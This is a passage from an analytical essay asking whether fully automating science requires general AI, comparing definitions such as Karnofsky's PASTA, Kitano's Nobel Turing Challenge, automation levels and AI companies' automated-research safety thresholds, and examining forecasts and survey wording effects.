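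Public trust may limit how much work people hand over to AI. Lovén defines "integration capacity" as the amount of AI judgement a scientific community will accept before it stops trusting the journals, conferences and grant panels that rely on that judgement. He argues that checking the AI's work can increase this capacity, but better tools alone can't. As far as he knows, nobody systematically collects data to measure it.

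The sealed institute for soil fungi can do its research without being trusted, but it needs trust to keep its income. If plant breeders ignored all its reports, its findings would be just as well tested, though its founders might stop funding the work.

### How much the remaining human work slows science

Suppose that producing one result takes one unit of work and that people must still do a share s of it. If machines do the rest a times as fast, output rises by a factor of

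1 / (s + (1 − s)/a).

As a grows, this factor approaches but never exceeds 1/s. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described a similar limit on parallel computing in 1967. If people must do 45% of the work, which is close to the share of research time that American investigators spend on paperwork, automating everything else makes output at most 2.2 times as large. If they must do 1%, the limit is 100 times. If the human tasks are no longer needed or machines take them over, s is zero and this limit disappears.

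The calculation assumes that the number of people and their working hours stay the same. Hiring twice as many administrators would double the limit. The calculation also assumes that each result needs a fixed amount of human work. If an ethics committee that now approves ten experiments at a time could approve a thousand with the same effort, its work per experiment would fall by 99%.

Waiting has a different effect from work. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, consider an imaginary project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, including three months of biological processes that nobody can hurry. If future AI makes the cognitive work 100 times as fast and the compressible laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project takes

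24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

The project is now ten times as fast as before, and the three months of waiting take up 83% of it, up from 8%. Even infinitely fast machines could make it only 12 times as fast as it was originally. But a laboratory with enough space could run a thousand such projects side by side, because cells in one incubator don't hold up cells in another. Biological waiting therefore delays each result but, unlike a shortage of human labour, doesn't limit how many results there can be.

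Institutional delays also consist mostly of waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which ethics approval took between 50 and 138 days on average and peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours per review in each round. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman (2026) says that biomedical grants take 12 to 18 months from submission to award. He points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's duration, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. He also describes the company Capable, which says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do so, it needed protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby as well as AI.

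Human work and institutional delay can therefore make automated research much slower than the machines are capable of. This is a reason to reform the institutions or give machines more of the work, but it doesn't show that people have to do any of it.

### Whether science is human by nature

Some writers think people have to take part in science, because without them it would no longer be science. Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI models learn about the world only through data and concepts that people have prepared, as AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had measured. This reason is weaker for machines that run their own experiments, such as the robot Adam, which learned things about yeast that nobody had told it.

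Her second reason would apply to any machine. She argues that scientists create knowledge through skilled practice and debate rather than simply collecting facts. They use agreed standards that reflect social and political values, and they don't always settle their disagreements. In her view, science has authority because it grows out of shared human goals, experiences and aspirations, and fully automating it would turn it into "a caricature of itself".

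Other accounts make people a necessary part of science in different ways. Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that science is mainly about deciding what deserves limited time and money, that these decisions need someone who can answer for them, and that an AI cannot do so. Information Matters' *In Defense of Human-Led Science* (2026) calls the years of training "constitutive" of being a scientist. On that view, copying a trained model cannot replace mentoring, because mentoring is partly meant to change the student.

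Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding that a community shares. They consider the objection that AI systems might one day join the scientific community, and that their understanding would then count as part of the community's. They reply that the AI systems' understanding still would not be human understanding, which people need in order to explain and challenge claims about the world they act on. A machine could teach people what it had discovered, but they would still have to understand it themselves.

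If the definition of science includes human participation, the sufficiency claim fails, because fully automating an activity means doing it without people. A general AI might argue more carefully than any scientist and choose better questions, but it would still not be one of the people the definition requires. Similarly, a machine that reached fairer verdicts than any jury would not be a jury of the defendant's peers.

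On this definition, the claim that fully automating science requires general AI is trivially true. If nothing can fully automate science, then nothing can do so without general AI, just as nobody can draw a square circle without a ruler. Science would also not be AI-complete, because general AI would not be enough to automate it.

The obvious objection is that this settles a question about machines by defining a word. The rules of athletics bar motorcycles from the 100 metres, but that doesn't mean motorcycles are slow. Similarly, the definition of science doesn't affect what machines can do. We could call everything in science except the human participation "machine inquiry" and still ask whether machines can find and test new knowledge without people, and whether they must be general AIs to do it.

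No one has to define science this way, either. Krenn and Champion look for criteria that could apply to both people and machines. For understanding, they start from a proposal by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Krenn and Champion admit that this is hard to apply to a computer program, so they turned it into a test of whether the machine can teach what it has learned. Even so, they expect people to keep setting the main directions of research and deciding how to divide resources.

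Buccella could defend her definition by arguing that if people refused to rely on any finding that a human community had not debated, machine inquiry could not do for society what science does now. But this defence rests on a prediction about people, which may be wrong. Patients accepted general anaesthesia because it worked, even though, as Heidari and Mohseni point out, doctors used it for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked.

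Musslick and colleagues avoid the dispute over definitions by distinguishing technological bounds on automation, which depend on what machines can do, from goal-related bounds, which depend on whether automating a task serves the aims of science. Because choosing a research question involves society's changing needs, they suggest that people should help set the aims of research and monitor whether it meets them. They add that in basic science people may prefer a theory they can understand to a more accurate model they can't. In applied science people may care more about prediction and control, so the case for automation is stronger. Botvinick and Gershman, in a debate published by Binz et al. (2025), likewise say that people should remain responsible for deciding the direction of science.

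Musslick and colleagues also describe a "paradox of automation". The more efficient an automated system becomes, the more its rare human interventions matter, because an error can multiply before anyone stops it. They note that a flawless system would not need this oversight. Better machines would weaken this reason for keeping people involved, but not the argument that people should choose the aims.

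These arguments about what people should do don't limit what machines can do. A country could follow all of this advice by voting on which diseases to study and then leaving every step of the research to machines. It would have automated the research function while deliberately keeping part of the scientific enterprise human. Another country could let a general AI choose the diseases as well, which might be a serious mistake even if the AI chose the same ones voters would have.

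## Definitions between the two extremes

People who forecast automated science, or write rules for it, usually define it as something between the research function alone and the whole scientific enterprise. Some definitions include choosing research topics but leave out teaching, and others cover only AI research. Whether automating science in these senses requires a general AI is an open question that depends on what the work demands and what the machines can do.

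At the two extremes, the wording of the definition largely determines whether fully automating science is AI-complete. The definitions in between add a few demanding tasks, most of which require judgement, to the basic cycle of forming and testing hypotheses. Nobody yet knows how much general intelligence those tasks take.

### Karnofsky's PASTA

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It refers to AI that could take over essentially all the human work needed to speed up progress in science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to forecast when AI would transform the world without debating general AI, and he thought something narrower could be enough to transform it.

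Which activities count depends on the word "needed". Teaching undergraduates may not count, because machines that can copy a trained model could speed up science without teaching anyone. Persuading a government to fund research counts only if progress would stall without the money. Physical work counts wherever progress depends on it. The definition covers technology as well as science, so it includes working out how to manufacture things. Karnofsky leaves open who chooses the goals. In his simplest illustration, an AI system plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement" while a panel of people rates its moves, so people still decide what counts as success. He calls this method wildly impractical and uses it only to explain how training might work.

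PASTA can be a single system or a collection of systems. Karnofsky imagines developers training separate AIs to write papers, criticise designs or judge originality, with "manager" AIs to divide up the work. He also imagines AIs that acquire generic abilities, such as learning from a textbook, and then study science much as a student does. An AI that could learn from any textbook would come close to general AI. The specialist AIs are more like Drexler's services and have the same weakness, which is that the managers might need a broad understanding of all the specialists' work.

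In an online discussion of the idea, a critic objected that even a marginal speed-up would satisfy the definition, although Karnofsky seemed in places to assume one of several orders of magnitude. The critic also thought full automation could arrive gradually, with growth rates much like today's. They argued that computers already do the vast majority of the work by the standards of earlier scientists, and that going from 90% to 99% automation could take years.

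Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, though he admitted that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven. His reasons were that AI systems could help build better AI systems, that past growth suggests a great acceleration if the number of human minds no longer limits it, and that some of the resulting technologies could themselves be transformative. He didn't say how fast progress would have to be to qualify. He put the chance of something sufficiently like PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, but without a threshold, two people could look at the same laboratories in 2036 and disagree about whether PASTA had arrived.

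The size of the speed-up also affects whether PASTA requires a general AI. By Amdahl's law, a k-fold speed-up leaves people less than 1/k of the original work. Doubling the pace of science leaves people almost half, which could include choosing every problem and handling every regulatory dispute. A hundredfold speed-up leaves people less than 1%, so machines would have to take over nearly everything that progress depends on.

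The claim that speeding up science requires broad AI abilities is therefore weak for a small speed-up and open for a large one. Whether it holds depends on which human activities still slow progress once machines do the rest. If these are mostly experiments and calculations, a collection of specialised machines might be enough. If the main delay for new drugs and power stations is persuading patients, neighbours and officials, the machines would need much broader abilities.

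### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano sets a standard for the quality of discoveries rather than their pace. The first goal of his Nobel Turing Challenge is a machine that "performs scientific research highly autonomously enabling scientific discoveries at scale". The second is a machine that also chooses research topics strategically and can explain "the value, methods, reasoning behind the discovery, and their applications and social implications". He writes that a machine that meets both goals will be "(almost) comparable to the top-level human scientist". He is right to include "almost", because neither goal covers teaching, raising money or running a department.

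Kitano includes physical work in his definition, calling fast, precise and cheap experimental systems mandatory. He cites an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that robots already on sale could automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols. The share of whole projects they could automate is probably lower, because a project usually needs several protocols. If a project needed ten, and each independently had an 87% chance of being suitable for robots, the chance that all ten were suitable would be only about 25%.

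Kitano expects the "AI Scientist" to be a set of software and hardware modules, with several instances exploring different specialities and sharing their findings. He allows a human expert to be one of the modules, though such a system would not be fully automated.

At first, people would give the machine fairly concrete instructions, such as to find a way of turning one type of cell into another, because "cure cancer" would be too abstract. Later the machine would decide what to investigate next, taking questions from published papers or researchers, or even picking them at random. Kitano doubts that it would ever be completely autonomous, because "the intention of the owner will influence the running of the system". Strategic choice of topic therefore means choosing within limits set by someone else, as it does for most human scientists.

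The claim that the first goal requires the full range of human abilities is hard to defend. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem came close to meeting that goal in one branch of mathematics, after people had picked the problem and decided where to concentrate the effort. Their work did not obviously require all of those abilities.

The second goal is harder to judge. If a machine discovers a gene variant that predicts early dementia, explaining its methods requires knowledge of genetics. Explaining the social implications requires knowledge far outside biology, such as what insurers might do with a test, why some families would rather not be told, and how the news might affect a marriage. But human scientists often cover the social implications of their work in a paragraph of platitudes at the end of a paper, and matching that would require much less knowledge.

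For the second goal, the requirement claim depends on whether a machine that knows only its own field and a few neighbouring ones can learn to choose important topics and foresee how its discoveries will affect people. Training a narrow model on mycology and comparing its choice of questions with a general model's would test the ability to choose topics. A similar experiment could test foresight by asking doctors, patients and insurers to grade the models' explanations of those effects.

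Kitano's criterion for success could give a different answer. He uses the Nobel Prize as a symbol and would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had reason to worry whether a candidate was a person. He points out that nobody has met Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, and that a developer could give an AI system a similar invented identity. If the committee could question a candidate on any topic, the candidate would have to pass a Turing test, which Yampolskiy showed to be AI-complete under his definition. That argument would fail if the committee could ask only about the candidate's own field, as in a test proposed by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, which Kitano mentions.

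### From Level Zero to Level Five

In their essay for the OECD, Zenil and King describe automation as a matter of degree. They adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **Level Zero:** people do everything.
- **Level One:** people describe the problem in full, and machines calculate or process data.
- **Level Two:** machines fully automate at least one important part of the discovery cycle, such as simulation.
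- **Level Three:** machines select or generate models, but people supply the range of hypotheses and solutions.
- **Level Four:** machines generate and explore hypotheses themselves, starting from information that people give them.
- **Level Five:** "full automation, covering all levels of discovery and with no human intervention".

A Level Five system would equal or surpass a human scientist. Zenil and King put only robot scientists at Level Four, and say these robots need almost no human help except with consumables.

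That remark makes "no human intervention" hard to interpret. If delivering reagents counts as intervention, a Level Five machine has to order its own from suppliers and find the money to pay for them. On this strict reading, Level Five includes fundraising and perhaps public relations, so it is close to automating the whole scientific enterprise.

The comparison with cars suggests a looser reading. A Level Five car needs no driver, but its owner still buys it, pays for the fuel and tells it where to go. A Level Five scientist could likewise have an owner who pays for its supplies and chooses its field. Zenil and King probably have something like this in mind, since they conclude that human scientists will decide how much freedom AI has to define its own problems. The sealed institute for soil fungi would then meet the requirement on human help.

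An institute that can study only fungi might still be too narrow for Level Five. On the scale for cars, Level Four means full automation within limits, such as on certain roads, and Level Five removes the limits. The institute is more like a Level Four car. But on the scale for science, Level Four machines differ from Level Five ones mainly in needing human input, so it is unclear whether a Level Five machine must work in every field.

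On the strict reading, the claim that fully automating science requires general AI is nearly true by definition. On the loose reading, the claim is hard to defend for a single field, which fits Zenil and King's own doubt that Nobel-level research needs a general AI. If the loose reading covers every field, the question is open. The answer then depends on whether separate specialist systems could cover the fields that study people, and any new fields that appear, without one system that understands them all. Participants in a 2020 workshop on Kitano's challenge expected Level Five systems to be widespread within 20 to 30 years, but they may not all have meant the same kind of system.

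### AI companies' thresholds

AI companies define automated research so that they can tell when their own models have become capable enough to need much stronger safeguards. Their definitions mostly cover AI research, which people do largely on computers.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including AI, energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it suits the models' current strengths. The company will consider the threshold met if its models can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. A general AI would therefore not meet the threshold if it cost fifty times as much as the staff it replaced.

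Anthropic also previously used a lower standard, a separate threshold set in March 2025 for fully automating entry-level AI research work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Replacing the entire staff is a much broader requirement than replacing beginners, because senior researchers decide what the beginners work on.

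Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold, which a model meets if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" presumably means every team, including those with the least routine work. If one team were enough, a model that could automate only the team with the most predictable work would qualify.

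OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its "Critical" level of self-improvement as "fully automated AI R&D" and gives two ways to reach it. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The lower "High" level corresponds to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

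All three companies also treat faster progress as a warning sign. Anthropic's alternative test is whether AI capabilities start improving twice as fast, with automation as a plausible cause, and Google has a separate level for substantial acceleration. These tests don't measure full automation. If progress is proportional to researchers' output, people could still be doing almost half the original work when progress is twice as fast, and almost a fifth when it is five times as fast. They could also still choose every research direction. The requirement claim is therefore weak for tests of speed, even though a company might call the result automated research.

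Tests of speed also need a clear unit of progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, says that OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months". It proposes stopping instead when models can complete tasks that take a person two months, and succeed 50% of the time. That would be easier to measure, but a model could meet this standard by doing long, well-specified engineering jobs without showing that it can choose research well.

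Replacing a research staff involves more than speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a classification by Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Nearly all of this is cognitive work. The communication is mainly with colleagues, and much of it might be unnecessary if they were machines too. Replacing the staff includes deciding what to work on, at least at the level of research projects. The company's executives, whom none of these thresholds mentions, would presumably still decide whether to build a more powerful model at all.

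Companies are still some way from this. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every human workday. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That small share is weak evidence by itself, since a research director can redirect a year's work in two sentences, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

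OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI expects it to work under human supervision, and *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop among the company's main goals. A system could therefore be an automated AI researcher in OpenAI's sense without fully automating AI research.

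Whether replacing the research staff requires a general AI is unclear. AI research might need more breadth than most fields, because its product is a general model. Somebody trying to improve a model's legal advice, poetry or medical opinions has to tell good output from bad. But researchers don't usually know all this themselves. They can hire lawyers and doctors to write examples and grade answers, and a machine that replaced only the researchers could do the same. The answer depends on whether good judgement about how to improve a general model requires broad knowledge of what the model is for, or whether a specialist in training methods can rely on other people's grades instead.

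The companies' own tests probably won't answer this. Google's framework applies to frontier models, which Google defines as displaying "significant generality". So the first model that Google finds to have crossed its threshold will be fairly general, whether or not the work requires generality.

### How far automated AI research could go

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It defines full automation as a state in which "the entire AI R&D process is being driven by AI systems". AI R&D here includes designing and manufacturing better hardware, so it involves some physical work. The report distinguishes the core work of running experiments and training models from other things an AI company needs, such as raising money, hiring people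 and managing office space. If "entire" covers only the core work, people could still run the company, but if it covers everything, the definition comes close to automating a whole institution.

Toner and colleagues rank the core work of AI research from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. AI research would be fully automated only when machines could do the work at the top, and they knew of no benchmarks for that work. The TASTE test has since measured one small part of it, choosing between research proposals, and the models did badly.

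The report describes four ways automation might proceed. In the first, machines do a growing share of the work and each improvement speeds up the next, so research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. In another, automation also spreads, but further advances become so hard to find that AI capabilities level off early. This possibility is a problem for OpenAI's definition, which equates fully automated research with recursive self-improvement, because machines could do all the research and still make slow progress.

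In the other two possibilities, people still have work to do. Some tasks, such as starting new research programmes, might remain hard to automate and limit the pace of everything else. Or progress might keep creating new kinds of work that machines can't yet do. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model.

The claim that full automation requires general intelligence is strongest if the set of research tasks keeps growing. Any collection of narrow skills, however large, would then always be slightly out of date, so full automation would need machines that could learn unfamiliar work as it appeared. That ability is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, but it might still have limits. A machine that could learn any new technique in AI research might be very bad at comforting a patient or running a restaurant.

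Participants disagreed about whether systems able to automate AI research would be "narrowly optimized for AI R&D or more generally capable". The answer depends largely on sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task. A system that learns from a few examples could move from AI research to chemistry or law fairly quickly, while one that needs huge amounts of data for each task would remain a specialist until somebody collected the data. Some fields also require long series of real experiments, each depending on the last, which would slow down even an efficient learner.

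This disagreement is mostly about the conversion claim, because it concerns what an automated AI laboratory could become. It is also relevant to the requirement claim. If AI research keeps changing, and only a system that learns new work quickly can keep up, the system may have to be fairly general before it can automate the field.

More evidence may not resolve the disagreement soon. People who expect slow progress can say that machines have automated only the tasks that are easy to specify and check, while people who expect fast progress can attribute each remaining failure to the software around the model. Toner and colleagues think measurements of long, "messy" tasks would help, because such tasks have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context and often involve other people.

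### Where facts can decide the question

Under the middle definitions, a discovery could refute the claim that fully automating science requires general AI. For example, Anthropic might replace its whole research staff with a model that could do little except AI research, or a specialised biology machine might choose topics as well as the best biologists and explain their consequences to the public.

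No such discovery could refute the claim about the whole enterprise, because if a machine did everything in science but lacked some important human ability, its critics could nearly always find a part of science that uses that ability. The claim about the research function has the opposite problem, since it has little support once people supply the question. Its defenders then have to argue that choosing questions is part of research. The middle definitions specify how much choosing the machine must do, and in how many fields.

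The table compares the definitions. "Open" means that the answer depends on the fact that follows.

| Definition | Physical work | Choice of goals | Communication | One system or many | Does it require a general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research function, one field | If the field needs it | Questions within the field | Reports to peers | Either | Hard to defend |
| PASTA | If progress depends on it | Not specified | If progress depends on it | Either | Unlikely for a small speed-up. Open for a large one: which human tasks still hold up progress? |
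| Kitano, first goal | Yes | People can choose | Not specified | Many modules | Hard to defend |
| Kitano, both goals | Yes | Machine, within its owner's aims | Includes social implications | Many modules | Open: can a specialist learn to choose topics and foresee social effects? |
| Level Five, loose reading | Yes, but people provide supplies | Questions within the owner's limits | Not specified | Not specified | Hard to defend for one field. Open for all: can separate specialists cover them? |
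| Level Five, strict reading | Yes, including supplies | Machine | Whatever funding requires | Not specified | Nearly true by definition |
| Anthropic, replacing research staff | Very little | Research projects | Mainly with colleagues | One or more models | Open: does improving a general model take broad knowledge? |
| Google, automating any team | Very little | The team's research | Mainly with colleagues | One model, perhaps inside a larger system | Open, for the same reason |
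| OpenAI, superhuman research agent | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | One agent | Open, for the same reason |
| Company tests of speed | Not specified | People can choose | Not specified | Either | Unlikely |
| Toner and colleagues, full automation | Includes making hardware | Strategy and leadership | Not specified | Many systems | Open: does research keep creating unfamiliar kinds of work? |
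| Scientific enterprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either | Nearly true by definition |

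## How arguments slide from one meaning to another

People can start an argument with one meaning of "fully automating science" and finish it with another, which philosophers call equivocation. It is hard to notice because the words don't change and each step looks true by itself.

### No burst of discovery before general AI

One such argument concludes that machines cannot cause a sudden burst of discoveries until somebody has built a general AI:

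1. Fully automating science includes automating mentoring, persuading and managing.
2. Only a general AI could do all of these as well as people do.
3. So nobody can fully automate science before there is a general AI.
4. Machines can cause a burst of discovery only once somebody has fully automated science.
5. So no burst of discovery can come before general AI.

The first three steps are about the scientific enterprise, but the fourth is plausible only if it is about the research function. Suppose sealed institutes like the one for soil fungi worked on batteries, crop diseases and antibiotics, and within two years made as many discoveries as people in those fields had made in the previous twenty. That would be a burst of discovery, but the enterprise would be far from fully automated, because universities would still be mentoring students and charities would still be seeking donations.

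No single meaning of "science" makes every step of the argument true. The first step is false if "science" means the research function, because producing new, tested knowledge doesn't include mentoring. Taking "science" to mean the enterprise instead makes the fourth step false.

The fourth step is too strong even for the research function, since machines could speed up discovery considerably while people still did part of the research. Erdil and Barnett reach a similar conclusion about the order of events without making this mistake, because they argue mainly from what research itself requires.

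### The same mistake in reverse

The opposite argument is that a machine has produced a publishable result unaided, so machines have automated science. Some people could then conclude that general AI has arrived, because only a general AI could automate science. Others could conclude that automating science never required general AI, because the machine plainly isn't one.

These conclusions contradict each other, although both start from the same result. They differ only because the two sides already held different beliefs about general AI. The result supports neither conclusion, because the meaning of "science" changes twice between the result and the conclusions.

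Arguments first slide from one result to the whole research function. A machine that answers one question may have been given that question by a person, and may fail at the next. For example, when one of the AI Scientist's three papers passed review at a workshop, people had supplied the theme and checked which papers were based on working code. Arguments then slide from the research function to the enterprise. A machine that produced such papers every week, on questions it had chosen itself, would still not have shown that it could run a department.

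People could have made the same mistake in 2009 by concluding from the robot Adam's work on yeast that no part of science needed a general AI.

Defenders of the reverse argument still have to show that a machine that can produce one good result unaided can also choose worthwhile questions and keep producing results in other fields. The evidence so far is against this, because the general models that do very well at mathematics have done badly at open-ended AI research.

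### The premise that would repair the first argument

The argument against an early burst of discovery lacks a premise connecting the scientific enterprise to the discoveries it produces. That premise could be that discoveries require mentoring, persuading, managing and the other tasks outside research.

A task can be indispensable to research without machines having to do it. A laboratory needs electricity but doesn't have to generate its own, and people could likewise go on doing the indispensable tasks while machines did the research. The argument also needs the premise that people couldn't do these tasks fast enough to keep up. If they couldn't, machines would have to take the tasks over before discovery could speed up dramatically.

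A commenter on *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong essay, argues that if a firm automates every job except the chief executive's, the human chief executive becomes a bottleneck and may slow the firm down by orders of magnitude. A competitor that automates that job too could then drive the firm out of the market. The human director of an otherwise automated laboratory might be in the same position.

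How much the director slows the laboratory depends on whether her work grows with its output. Her work would grow if she had to approve every experiment, but not if she only set a budget once a year.

The premise is therefore more plausible in some fields than in others. Every drug trial, unlike a proof, needs somebody to persuade new patients to take part before it can produce a result. Mentoring is weak support for the premise in any field, because being able to copy a trained model greatly reduces the need to train successors.

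AI companies provide some direct evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which measures what AI models can do, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate.

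People at Anthropic still raise the money, hire staff and decide what the company is for. So some acceleration has come before machines took over those tasks, which refutes the premise for small speed-ups. This is weak evidence about large ones, which would leave much less room for human managers.

A better test would be to count the hours people spend on management, fundraising and approvals for each research result as a laboratory automates. If the hours per result stayed the same while output grew, the premise would look right for that field. If the hours per result kept falling, people could still do these tasks during a very large burst of discovery.

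### Whether the ambiguity matters if both arrive together

Some forecasters could reply that confusing these meanings makes little practical difference. If machines take over research one year and the rest of scientists' work the next, a person who confuses the two will be wrong by about a year, which is less than the error in most technology forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts support this reply, as they expect two milestones in quick succession. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives roughly when an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the first would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that the second would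 arrive before 2028.

The first milestone is close to automating the research function in one field. A company could prefer the AI researchers even if they were useless at mentoring, as long as their results made up for it. The second is close to automating the enterprise, except for physical work.

If these forecasts are right, a student deciding whether to start a six-year doctorate can probably ignore the difference between the two milestones. The reply is reasonable for decisions like that, but much weaker for decisions about what to do between the milestones. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to pause or slow frontier AI development before the first milestone, because they think companies are not on track to make such a researcher safe. A law that took effect only when AI could do all white-collar work would come too late for that.

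The gap may also be short because the first milestone helps cause the second. The group's main model includes the effect of automated research on the speed of further research. So even if the milestones were only months apart, a burst of discovery in AI research would have come first, and general AI would be one of its products. The first faulty argument rules out this order of events.

Nobody can be sure that the gap will be short, either. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they leave a 35–65% chance that the second milestone will come after 2027. They have also changed quickly. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that the first milestone would come before 2029. Even his model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's report implied.

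Laboratory work could lag further behind, since AI that can do all white-collar work still can't handle a live mouse. We can only find out whether the ambiguity is harmless by distinguishing the two kinds of automation and forecasting each separately, as Lifland and colleagues do.

### Sixty-nine years between two questions

Surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can matter. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform humans at everything. It words the question in two ways and gives each version to a different, randomly chosen group.

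One version, about tasks, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, about occupations, defines "full automation of labor" as arriving when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both are told to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

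*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For each wave of the survey, the table shows when the average curve reached a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% | Gap at 50% |
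|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first wave of the survey, had already found the same gap, with researchers expecting full automation of labor much later.

Respondents expected machines to master every occupation decades after they master every task, but this gap should hardly exist. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. According to the LessWrong essay, whose author used to work at AI Impacts, the survey's designer meant "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations, in which case machines should master every occupation no later than every task.

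Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They suggest that respondents may have counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem further away.

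*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests that the main cause is probably what people imagine a task to be. If tasks are narrow and well specified, an occupation also includes responsibilities too vague to count as tasks. Being a scientist differs from answering a research question in a similar way. The two groups may therefore have been thinking about different achievements, though the survey can't show whether they were.

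There is a smaller gap in the same survey between a research task and the occupation of AI researcher. The task was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human input. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of being feasible by 2042. They expected automating the occupation to take longer than any of the survey's 39 tasks, the slowest of which had a date of 2050.

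One survey gives three answers, spanning 74 years, to the question of when AI will automate AI research. The date is 2042 if writing a good paper is enough, after 2050 if machines must do the whole job, and 2116 if automating research has to wait for a machine that can do every human job.

The second answer also conflicts with the forecast that machines will do every task by 2047, since an AI researcher's work is made up of tasks. But different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ* that respondents skipped the question about AI researchers more than any other ordinary question, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

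These dates are imprecise. In the 2023 survey, people asked for the year matching a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. In the second group, people answering about occupations gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, so a date like 2116 comes partly from extrapolating beyond their answers.

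Several of the survey's forecasts are also outdated. Respondents gave an even chance that AI could solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in 2026. A strict reader could say that nobody has met the milestone, because the survey requires a solution "without more input from humans" and OpenAI's staff moved agents and ideas between groups. It would still be odd to call 2050 a good forecast. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026.

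The old survey answers are still useful as evidence of how much wording matters, but people who quote them often leave the wording out. The LessWrong essay notes that most reports of the surveys mention only the question about tasks, so readers learn that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 but not that the other question gave 2116. Combining the two questions gives 2073, which is a fair compromise if both groups had the same event in mind. Otherwise, 2073 isn't a forecast of any particular event.

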